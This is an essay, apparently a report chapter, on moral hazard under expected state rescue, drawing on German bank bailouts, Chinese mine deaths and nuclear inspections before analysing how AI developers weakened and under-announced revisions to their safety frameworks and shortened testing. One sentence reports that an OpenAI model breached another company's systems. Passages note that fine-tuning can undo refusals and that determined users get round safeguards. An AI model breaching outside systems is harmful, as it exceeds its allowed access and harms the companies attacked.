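Unlike a guarantee, a bank's expectation of rescue is usually not written down. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, tried to estimate it for 3,517 German banks between 1995 and 2006. They could not simply compare rescued banks with the rest, because banks are rescued only when they are in trouble, whether from bad luck or carelessness.

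They worked in two steps. Among banks in distress, they estimated what made a rescue more likely:

chance of rescue = Φ(α·X + β·Z)

X stands for a bank's own features and the state of the local economy, such as its size, its bad loans and regional unemployment. Z stands for features of the region that should affect rescues but not the bank's choices, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers used the result to predict a chance of rescue for every bank, including healthy ones. They then estimated whether banks with a higher predicted chance of rescue got into distress more often:

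chance of distress = Φ(γ·(chance of rescue) + κ·X)

If γ is positive, banks that can expect a rescue take more risk.

The regional features in Z were mostly political. Rescues were less likely around state elections, perhaps because rescues are unpopular with voters, and more likely in states that had often rescued banks before. Their likelihood also depended on which parties were in the state government.

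Each extra percentage point in a bank's predicted chance of rescue raised its chance of distress by 0.072 percentage points. The predicted chance of rescue was 38% for a typical low-expectation bank and 89% for a typical high-expectation bank. That difference of two standard deviations raised the yearly chance of distress from 6.2% to 9.9%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that regional politics affects risk only through rescues. That may not hold, because lending by German savings banks follows the electoral calendar, according to *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* (2015). Elections can therefore change how much risk a bank takes without changing its hopes of rescue. The estimate would understate moral hazard if loose lending caused distress in the election year, when rescues are rarer, and overstate it if the loans went bad a year or two later, when rescues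 were common again.

Dam and Koetter partly answer this objection by leaving out the savings banks and the Landesbanken. The effect then rises from 0.072 to 0.101 points, so politically directed lending at government-owned banks does not produce the result. But local politicians also sit on the boards of many private and cooperative banks and could influence lending there.

A second difficulty is the definition of distress. Dam and Koetter count a bank as distressed if it received new capital or had to merge with a healthier bank, and they assume that every rescued bank would otherwise have closed. Suppose two regions each have 100 banks, and two in each region have to merge. The rescue fund in the first region supports three weak banks, while a more generous fund in the second supports eight. The first region then has five distressed banks and a rescue rate of 60%, and the second has ten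 and a rate of 80%. Rescues and distress rise together even if the banks in both regions are equally careful.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because banks with a higher predicted chance of rescue were also riskier by other measures. They had more bad loans, less stable profits and more exposure to changes in interest rates.

The banking associations' insurance funds, not taxpayers, paid for these rescues. Dam and Koetter therefore provide evidence that banks take less care when someone else will bear a loss, but only indirect evidence about state protection. Most of the effect comes from cooperative banks, which their customers own. Sharma, by contrast, treated customer-owned American lenders as largely unaffected by the end of rescues.

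The study also tested whether supervisors could counteract the effect. Warnings made no difference. Actions against a bank's managers, such as limiting their responsibilities, cut the chance of distress by 0.62 points on average but had no clear effect on the other measures of risk. Fines worked more consistently across the risk measures, though supervisors rarely used them.

### Reported safety and actual risk

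A bank can look safe on the measures it reports while its real risk grows. Dam and Koetter found that a higher chance of rescue had no visible effect on banks' core capital ratios, the standard measure of how much loss a bank can absorb. They suspect managers seldom adjust this ratio. But banks with a higher chance of rescue got into trouble more often, so an observer who tracked only core capital would have wrongly concluded that expected rescues did not matter.

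In 2004, Sachsen LB set up a company called Ormond Quay, whose investments did not appear on the bank's balance sheet. By July 2007, Ormond Quay held about $11.4 billion in securities, most of them backed by mortgages. It funded them almost entirely with loans that usually had to be renewed within 30 days, and its equity covered only 0.3% of the securities' value. It still had the best short-term credit rating because Sachsen LB had promised to cover its debts. At the end of 2006, the bank's exposure to companies of this kind equalled 37% of its total assets.

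The other Landesbanken did much the same on a smaller scale relative to their size. Fischer and colleagues report that Landesbanken backed 6.0% of the world market in this type of short-term debt in 2000 and 8.4% in 2006, a large share for a handful of regional banks. In 2007, the year rescues of Landesbanken began, the rating agency Standard & Poor's still judged the possible effect on German banks manageable.

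The source of the data matters in the savings-bank study because borrowers' accounts showed risks that the banks might have preferred to play down. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is an outside evaluator's own test results.

### Effects on unprotected rivals

According to Fischer and colleagues, Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel's study of OECD banks found extra risk-taking only among the rivals of protected banks. An investigator who looked only at the protected banks would have found no effect.

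Germany's other banks became riskier after the savings banks lost their advantage, although by the same logic they should have become safer. One likely reason is the recession. Another is that competition had not yet eased, because the Landesbanken could still sell guaranteed bonds until 2005 and were lending to risky firms at low rates.

The savings banks may also have shifted some of their risk to the control group, since firms that could no longer borrow from them might have gone to cooperative banks instead. If such borrowers caused half of the other banks' decline in stability, the difference-in-differences estimate would fall from 1.14 to 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82. The real figure is probably closer to 1.14, since the savings banks' share of business lending fell only from about 22% to 21%. But risky borrowers did move between banks in this period. Fischer and colleagues found that firms that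 switched from other banks to Landesbanken after 2001 had lower safety scores than those that stayed, though the researchers could not tell whether the firms' old lenders had turned them away.

AI developers also share customers, staff and investors. If one developer lost its protection and turned down a dangerous contract, a rival might accept it. The first developer would then look more careful than its rival, even though the overall danger had not changed.

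### What AI researchers lack

The comparison of savings banks with their rivals covered 1,329 banks. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which is closer to the number of Landesbanken (eight).

The bank researchers also had 230,562 yearly records of individual borrowers, so they could see a bank becoming less careful long before it failed. An outsider can measure the risk of a loan to a weak firm on the day the bank makes it. Nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a newly released AI model will cause a disaster, and disasters are too rare to estimate that chance by counting them.

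Finally, the bank researchers could split their data at July 2001, but an AI developer's hope of rescue may have grown gradually, with no clear date for a similar split.

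## Safety lapses that inspectors did not record: Chinese firms and US nuclear plants

The researchers who studied German savings banks could measure risk from borrowers' accounts, which the banks did not write. In many other industries, most of what outsiders know about safety comes from inspectors or the companies themselves. This makes moral hazard harder to find, because a government that protects a company may also inspect it less closely. The company can then become more dangerous without its record getting worse. Two economists who studied Chinese companies avoided this problem by counting deaths. A third, who studied US nuclear plants, tried to estimate how many violations inspectors had missed.

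### Deaths at politically connected companies

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals and construction between 2008 and 2013. They read the CVs of each company's chairman, chief executive and their deputies. They counted a company as connected if any of these people had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. They excluded more junior officials, who might not have outranked the safety authorities.

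Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and the others had 0.024. The connected companies were much larger and the state owned more of their shares, but their death rate was still about three times as high after adjustment for these and other differences. Fisman and Wang then looked only at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. These companies had 0.099 deaths per 1,000 employees in their connected years and 0.039 in their other years. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a draft of the paper, Fisman and Wang (2013) reported that the death rate at connected companies was five times the rate elsewhere.

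Deaths are a better measure than violations when inspectors may favour a company. An inspector who does not want to offend a former mayor can ignore a missing guardrail much more easily than a worker's death. Chinese companies also had to report deaths to the government and to investors, and the two sets of figures nearly matched.

The death counts depend on what companies disclose. The share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold between 2007 and 2008, when stricter rules took effect, so the study starts in 2008. Fisman and Wang also checked accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide, and found them more than three times as common at connected companies. If connected companies were better at hiding deaths, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

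Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so the researchers searched newspapers for reports of major ones. The figures below are the share of years in which a newspaper reported a major violation, for companies whose connections changed.

| | Years without a death | Years with a death |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0% | 15.8% |
| Not connected | 4.6% | 16.0% |

This pattern suggests that connections kept inspectors away until somebody died. But the percentages imply that, in years without a death, there were only eight reports in 173 unconnected years and none in 64 connected years. At the unconnected rate, the connected years would have produced about three reports, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. Newspapers may also have been reluctant to write about well-connected companies, regardless of what inspectors found.

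Across all years, with or without deaths, newspapers reported a violation in 5.9% of connected years and 7.2% of unconnected ones. By that measure, the companies looked slightly safer when they were connected, although their death rate was two and a half times as high in those years.

### Whether leniency caused the deaths

Connected companies may have taken less care because they expected lenient inspectors. Alternatively, companies that were already dangerous, or about to become so, may have hired former officials to protect them.

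Comparing a company with itself in other years controls for lasting differences between companies, such as unstable rock that makes a mine dangerous whoever sits on the board. The comparison does not rule out that a company hired a former mayor because it was about to start a riskier project.

Fisman and Wang found that in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares of companies that had hired former officials fell by about 9% relative to other companies' shares. They argue that investors should have worried less about accidents at these companies if the officials had been hired to limit the damage from accidents the companies saw coming. The fall in share prices counts against that motive, but a company may still have hired a former official to help get a dangerous project approved.

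Connected executives also tended to leave after a death, which may exaggerate the result for companies whose connections changed. Suppose that connections had no effect on safety but that every connected executive left after a fatal accident. A company's last connected year would then always include a death, while later years would include one only at the normal rate, so connections would appear to increase deaths. The comparison across all companies largely avoids this bias but is more easily distorted by lasting differences between companies.

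Changes in the inspectors' own incentives provide better evidence of leniency. From 2005, Chinese provinces began to adopt "No safety, no promotion" rules, under which local officials could be promoted only if their area met its safety target. Fisman and Wang use a simple model to explain why such rules might matter most at connected companies. Suppose a company that skips its precautions has a probability p of a fatal accident each year, and that after one accident it has to become safe. Over two years the chance of an accident is p + (1 − p)·p, or p(2 − p). If a death costs the responsible official D in career prospects and an inspection costs a in effort and trouble, inspecting such a company is worthwhile only if:

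a < p(2 − p)·D

Suppose p is 10% and D is 100, so the right-hand side is 19. The official inspects an ordinary company, where a is 5, but not a connected one, where a is 30. A promotion rule that doubles D raises the right-hand side to 38, and the official then inspects the connected company too.

The death rates in provinces that adopted a rule during the study fit this prediction.

| Deaths per 1,000 employees | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
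|---|---|---|---|
| Connected companies | 0.166 | 0.027 | −0.139 |
| Other companies | 0.025 | 0.017 | −0.008 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −0.139 − (−0.008) = −0.131. With all provinces included and adjustments for other differences, it is −0.087, which is still enough to remove the whole gap between connected and unconnected companies.

Some of the drop may have other causes. Connected companies had more deaths to prevent, so any stricter enforcement would probably have reduced deaths more there than at other companies. The rules also gave officials a new reason to hide deaths, perhaps with the help of companies they knew well.

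Under the model, connected companies should also have lost their extra profits once inspectors treated everyone alike, but the data do not show this. Fisman and Wang suggest that the companies began using their influence to avoid pollution fines instead. Connected companies did receive fewer of these fines where a promotion rule was in force, but this could also be because they polluted less.

Leniency probably explains part of the gap in deaths, though the study cannot show how much. Connected companies received this leniency before an accident and were not rescued afterwards. Once a worker had died, newspapers reported violations at these companies as often as at others, and their extra profits disappeared. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it expected regulators to leave it alone until a disaster and then punish it severely. Such leniency could make it less careful even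 if it had no hope of a bailout.

### Missed violations at US nuclear plants

Few industries have enough deaths to count, so researchers usually have to work with violations. An inspector's records depend on two things:

recorded violations = violations × probability of detection

Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and inspectors detect 40% of them, so they record 40. The company then gains political protection. It takes less care and commits 200 violations, but inspectors now look less closely and detect only 20%, so they still record 40. If violations had risen only to 150, the record would have fallen to 30 and the company would have appeared safer.

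A control group does not solve this problem, because detection falls only at the protected company. A difference-in-differences analysis of inspection records would show no effect in the first case and an improvement in the second.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, estimated violations and their detection together, using more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method allows for violations that inspectors missed or that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein also examined whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for serious safety events.

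The number of recorded violations equals the number that occurred multiplied by the share inspectors detected, so separating the two requires something that affects only one of them. Differences between inspectors can serve this purpose. Suppose that two inspectors visit similar plants, and one records four violations per visit while the other records two. Because the plants are similar, the first inspector must be detecting twice as large a share, but the shares could be 100% and 50% or 20% and 10%.

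Estimating the actual shares requires further assumptions about the statistical pattern of violations and detection. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) calls the assumptions in the 1989 study "rather arbitrary". *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991), a study of American tax returns, estimated that the average examiner found about half of the evasion, but warned readers to treat that figure with caution.

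The evidence that inspectors differ is stronger. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson report in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap* that Feinstein found significant variation between individual NRC inspectors. They found the same in about 14,000 inspections of American drug factories. After adjustment for differences between the factories, some inspectors were 30% more likely than the median inspector to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely.

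Inspectors may miss violations because they lack experience, not only because they are lenient. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that nuclear plants farther from the NRC's regional offices tend to get less experienced inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, describes something closer to leniency. NRC inspectors told the agency's Inspector General that they had been discouraged from finding violations. A distant plant and a favoured one could have equally short lists of violations, so a short list by itself is poor evidence of either safety or political protection.

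It is also hard to know how much the NRC misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency, suggests that inspectors may look at as few as one in twenty tasks at a plant. The NRC found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The true number was about 24,000 if inspectors detected half of all violations, and about 243,000 if they detected 5%. They probably detected more than 5%, since they can concentrate on the riskiest tasks, but the count alone is compatible with either total.

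A second set of inspections can reveal problems that the first set missed. The US nuclear industry has its own inspection body, whose reports were secret. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained some of these reports and compared them with the public reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

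### Industries that report on themselves

When companies write their own safety records, detecting lapses also depends on the companies' willingness to report them. Managers of French nuclear plants must report significant safety events to the regulator, but they may fail to notice an event or choose not to report it. Local commissions also monitor the plants and inform the public, on annual budgets of about €5,000 to more than €190,000.

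Bizet and colleagues studied whether closer monitoring by these commissions made the plants safer. Local governments might spend more on watching a plant that worries them, so the researchers used budget changes caused by errors in those governments' revenue forecasts. They measured safety by the plants' reliability and automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers could not hide because both are visible in electricity production.

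An extra €2,000 in a commission's budget increased managers' compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but the researchers found no significant increase in care. Closer monitoring therefore made the plants' records look worse without making the plants more dangerous. Conversely, a plant that was monitored less closely could report fewer events and look better.

AI developers are in a similar position because they write most of the public record of their own safety, and outsiders have few counted harms comparable to workplace deaths to check it against. A developer that took less care because it expected protection could look no worse than its rivals, just as German banks with a high chance of rescue reported normal capital ratios.

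Testing makes the problem worse because it both reduces danger and produces the evidence of danger. A developer that halves its testing may release a model with more faults and publish a system card that lists fewer of them. In the formula, the same decision raises violations and lowers detection. A long list of faults may therefore be a sign of care, and ranking developers by the number of problems they disclose could put them in the wrong order.

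Changes in outside scrutiny have a similar effect. Some developers gave evaluators much more access in late 2026, so evaluators may now find more problems at those companies even if the companies' conduct has not changed. Events that a developer cannot hide, such as a release date or the removal of a published commitment, are more reliable evidence of what it did, as the reactor shutdowns were for nuclear plants. But these events measure harm much less directly than a count of deaths does.

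## Revisions to published safety frameworks

Anyone who kept the old version of a safety framework can see which promises the developer has deleted, though the developer may not point out the deletions. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found that three quarters of the changes to existing promises weakened them. Developers clearly announced only about a third of all their changes. Companies might well behave this way if they were becoming less careful because they expected state protection. But the weakening began before US policy became more favourable to the industry in 2025, and it also occurred at a South Korean company with no obvious claim to American help.

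### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment here is any statement that binds a developer to a practice, however loosely, with wording that ranges from "must" to "may".

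For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. A commitment counted as changed if the revision altered at least one of six things:

- what it covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act or take part
- how binding it is, as when "will" becomes "may"
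- what the developer discloses
- what the developer must do after a given test result

Microsoft, for example, weakened its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. This rule slightly exaggerates the result, because leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

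The 75% represents 230 of 306 changes, including commitments that disappeared or moved elsewhere. It does not mean that developers weakened three quarters of their commitments, because about 43% of those in the older versions did not change. The figure also excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only 48% of all changes.

Zhu then checked how much a reader could learn from developers' own accounts of their revisions, such as change logs or blog posts. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Of the other developers' 392 changes, including additions, 64% failed a strict standard, under which the account had to make clear that a commitment had changed and in which direction. When the account only had to mention the kind of commitment that changed, 30% failed. Microsoft's change to its six-month reviews passed only this lenient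 standard, because the company wrote that it was "adjusting" the schedule without mentioning that the reviews could become less frequent.

Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the area of a weakened promise as that of a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about what they had weakened. Zhu does not infer that they meant to conceal the changes, since the people who write change logs may be keener to describe new features. An unannounced change is evidence of poor disclosure, not of less careful testing. But someone who follows only the announcements will think the frameworks are stronger than they are.

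### What the counts can support

Language models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain and disputed cases. All the independent checks also used versions of Claude, so no human except Zhu has coded the changes. On a sample of fifty, the share of weakenings was 77% and 78% using codes from two other Claude models, and 85% using Zhu's. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than the exact percentages. Claude also coded Anthropic's promises alongside its rivals', but the results are among the least flattering to Anthropic, so they show no obvious favouritism.

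More seriously, the study counts changes without weighing their importance. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", though its 2025 framework still included a narrower promise to pause training. The study counts this replacement as one weakening, the same as Microsoft's less frequent discussions. A developer that loosened ten trivial commitments and tightened one vital one would have a weakening share of 91%, even if its framework had become much safer.

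### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. Zhu counted 32 changes to existing commitments and judged that 30 of them weakened the commitment.

The most controversial change concerned rivals. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the revision, gives four conditions:

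1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

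Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who took the clause permitting OpenAI to lower its safeguards as proof that "competitive pressure" governs its decisions. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about its rivals when it wrote the framework, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguards. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders will know when it uses the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical commentary, welcomes the clause partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

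The clause could also spread moral hazard from one company to another. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's score 80. A rival that expects a government rescue releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could then lower its own to 41 if it met the other conditions. It would be responding to competition, but the original cause would be the rival's expectation of rescue. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to the total danger once anyone can get dangerous help from the rival's model.

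Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI's, have provisions for measuring the company against other developers. They point out that if one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the rest. They also give the reply of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its competitors are less strict.

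A less visible change concerned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Testers use it because a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may help after fine-tuning. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for the specific kind of misuse being tested. The 2025 framework mentions such testing only as an example of what OpenAI might do if it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Goldman and Kahn report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the difference and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In its twelve-item change log, OpenAI promises more detail on how it tests for dangerous abilities but does not mention dropping this promise.

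A footnote contains a related change. If a model falls below OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capabilities, versions the company fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable. Zhu counted this as an unannounced weakening.

OpenAI can defend both changes. Most users cannot retrain a model without its weights, and the framework requires a new assessment if OpenAI offers customers fine-tuning that makes the earlier tests out of date. These defenses do not cover the risk that someone steals the weights.

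The promise may not have affected OpenAI's testing anyway. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had ignored both this promise and one to have independent third parties audit its results. The commentary calls the new wording on third parties "weaker but more honest". If this is right, OpenAI revised its promises to match what it already did. The lapse in care would then have happened at some point in the previous sixteen months, and the date of the revision would not be evidence about its cause.

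OpenAI explained that it had learned from its tests and from outside experts, and that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases. The need for speed fits competition better than the hope of a rescue. However, a developer that expected a rescue would be unlikely to give that reason publicly.

### Changes at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In a February 2025 draft of its safety framework, xAI promised that outside specialists would try to break its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI dropped this promise from the August 2025 version and wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers, but changed this to say that it may do so.

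The August version also left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. It looks as though xAI changed its rules to suit its product. A company that expected state protection might do this, but so might one that was in a hurry or had decided its thresholds were too low. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because xAI also won a US Defense Department contract in July.

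Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer in September 2025. It had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three councils that oversaw safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety arguments, but now says it may do so if necessary. In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". By Zhu's strict standard, it clearly announced none of the 17 weakenings.

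The next version, in April 2026, instead made more changes that strengthened the framework (ten) than weakened it (six). Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten and, again, none of the six.

Meta was more open about its most striking change, which it listed in its change log. In April 2026 it changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The two policies differ less than the wording suggests, because the old version also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids release without strong evidence that the safeguards achieve this. In the same revision, Meta strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57.

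An earlier change at Meta was much harder to notice. In March 2025 the company replaced the file containing its framework without giving it a new version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones. Zhu's twelve pairs leave out such replacements.

Any of these revisions may have changed only the documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer can even strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public ones. OpenAI's practice became stricter in at least one respect under its weaker framework. By August 2026, after one of its models had breached another company's systems, OpenAI was monitoring far more of its training and testing. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

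### Revisions and state protection compared

If state protection caused developers to weaken their safety promises, those that gained protection should have weakened them more afterwards than before, and more than developers without it. American policy changed in the industry's favour at least twice during this period. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers to report safety test results to the government. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which could have led them to expect favourable treatment as military suppliers.

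The table below lists Zhu's counts by date. The weakening share is W/(W + S), where W is the number of commitments a developer weakened, removed or relocated and S is the number it strengthened. For Anthropic's 2024 revision, this is 47/(47 + 10), or 82%. The last column gives W as a share of all commitments in the earlier version.

| Date | Developer | W | S | Weakening share | Share of earlier commitments |
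|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | 47 | 10 | 82% | 64% |
| February 2025 | xAI | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 94% | 73% |
| August 2025 | xAI | 17 | 10 | 63% | 40% |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 17 | 7 | 71% | 52% |
| December 2025 | xAI | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 69% | 23% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 93% | 81% |
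| April 2026 | Meta | 11 | 13 | 46% | 22% |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 38% | 15% |
| June 2026 | xAI | 24 | 10 | 71% | 50% |
| July 2026 | Naver | 11 | 4 | 73% | 65% |

Anthropic revised its framework in 2024 before the presidential election, and OpenAI revised its own about two months before it won its defence contract. These dates do not fit a simple account in which developers first gained protection and then weakened their frameworks. Adding up the changes in each period gives the following shares.

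| Period and developers | Weakenings | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025: Anthropic | 47 of 57 | 82% |
| January to June 2025: xAI and OpenAI | 31 of 33 | 94% |
| After the contracts: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | 121 of 165 | 73% |
| After the contracts: Meta, Microsoft and Naver | 31 of 52 | 60% |

Naver, a South Korean technology company, is the most useful comparison because it has little reason to expect a rescue from the US government, yet its weakening share matches that of the three defence contractors. It also weakened 65% of its earlier commitments, a larger share than xAI or Google DeepMind weakened in any one revision. Naver had promised to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In 2026 it replaced this promise with criteria based on how people would use a system and what effects it might have. Its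 case is evidence only against American protection as the explanation, since Naver may hope for help from its own government.

The contractors weakened their promises more than the other three companies taken together, as moral hazard would predict. But most of the gap comes from one document, Anthropic's revision of February 2026. Without it, the share of the contractors' changes that weakened a promise falls from 73% to 62%. Anthropic published the revision during a dispute with the Pentagon, when it had less reason than the other contractors to expect official favour. If each revision counts equally, regardless of how many changes it contains, the average share is 60% for the contractors and 63% for the others.

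If additions count as strengthenings, the contractors look worse, at 52% against 25% for the comparison group. Much of this gap comes from Meta's 57 additions. Without Meta, the comparison group's figure is 44%.

All six revisions that the contractors made after the contracts came from companies that had revised their frameworks before, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver were each making their first revision in Zhu's collection. Any difference between the groups could therefore be due to their revision history instead of the contracts. Meta and Microsoft may also be protected, since Microsoft has long supplied the US military and the government might rescue any large American developer.

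These results don't rule out a large effect of protection in either direction, because there are so few revisions to compare. Only one of the twelve came before January 2025. Even if it had had the lowest weakening share, the probability of it ranking last by chance would be one in twelve, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison between contractors and the rest is just as imprecise. A standard calculation that weights each revision equally and treats them all as independent gives a range for the contractors' weakening share from about 35 points lower than the rest to 29 points higher.

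A difference-in-differences estimate is impossible for now. Anthropic is the only developer with revisions both before and after January 2025, and no unprotected company has an earlier revision to serve as a comparison. Anthropic's share rose from 82% to 93%, but the rise is hard to interpret because developers may already have expected a rescue in 2024.

### Regulation and badly calibrated promises

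Developers can weaken their promises for reasons other than protection or competition. Microsoft said it had changed its review schedule to match its regulatory obligations, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for a framework review at least every twelve months. A legal minimum may have given the company a reason to relax a stricter promise.

California's fines for breaking a published framework could also have encouraged companies to weaken their promises more widely. But the share of changes that weakened a framework was 78% in revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% in later ones. Companies may have prepared for the law before it took effect, though OpenAI and Anthropic were already weakening their promises well before it passed.

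The most innocent explanation for these revisions is that developers wrote their early promises before they knew what they would need. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had published its first framework well before its models approached dangerous levels of ability. It is now rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

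At least one early plan was plainly a mistake. OpenAI had planned to check its safeguards by rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards in place. Safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, so a model could pass even if a determined user could get around them. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also describes the old approach as confused, which makes the company's explanation easier to believe.

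The age of the frameworks supports the same conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023, and 87% of the changes in their first revisions weakened them. The figure is 73% for Naver, which wrote its framework in 2024, and 54% for Microsoft and Meta, which wrote theirs in February 2025. Developers that started later could learn from the others' mistakes, so they may have had less to correct. With only five companies, though, the pattern could be a coincidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are also close competitors, which could explain why they loosened their frameworks more.

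Bad calibration is a poor explanation for some of the other changes, because a developer that discovers a threshold is wrong would normally replace it with a better one. Google DeepMind removed its example of a doubling in the speed of AI progress without giving a new number. xAI had promised to release only models that were dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test, but by June 2026 it had replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. Both companies may have found these things hard to measure, but the new wording also makes it harder to show that they have broken a promise.

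Whether a promise seems too strict to a developer also depends on who it expects to pay for a disaster. In the earlier testing example, a developer that comes to expect the state to absorb half its loss does best to halve its testing, so a promise that matched its old testing time now looks twice as strict as it should be. Its managers could sincerely conclude that they had promised too much, even though the model was as dangerous and the tests as useful as before.

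## Shorter testing and late safety reports

How long a developer tests a model and when it publishes the results are better evidence of its care than the wording of its safety framework. OpenAI gave outside testers months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but gave some only days with its models in 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI also released models in 2025 without the usual system card. Competition explains most of this better than state protection does. Very short testing periods had appeared by September 2024, before American policy became more favourable to the industry, and Google published late although it has little need of a government rescue.

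### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had slashed the time and resources it spent on safety tests (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). She spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. Her sources blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

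OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Criddle's figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because they compare the usual testing period for GPT-4 with the shortest one for o3. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had been working on the model and its release plan since early August 2022, about seven months before the launch. But OpenAI also used those months to retrain the model and build safeguards.

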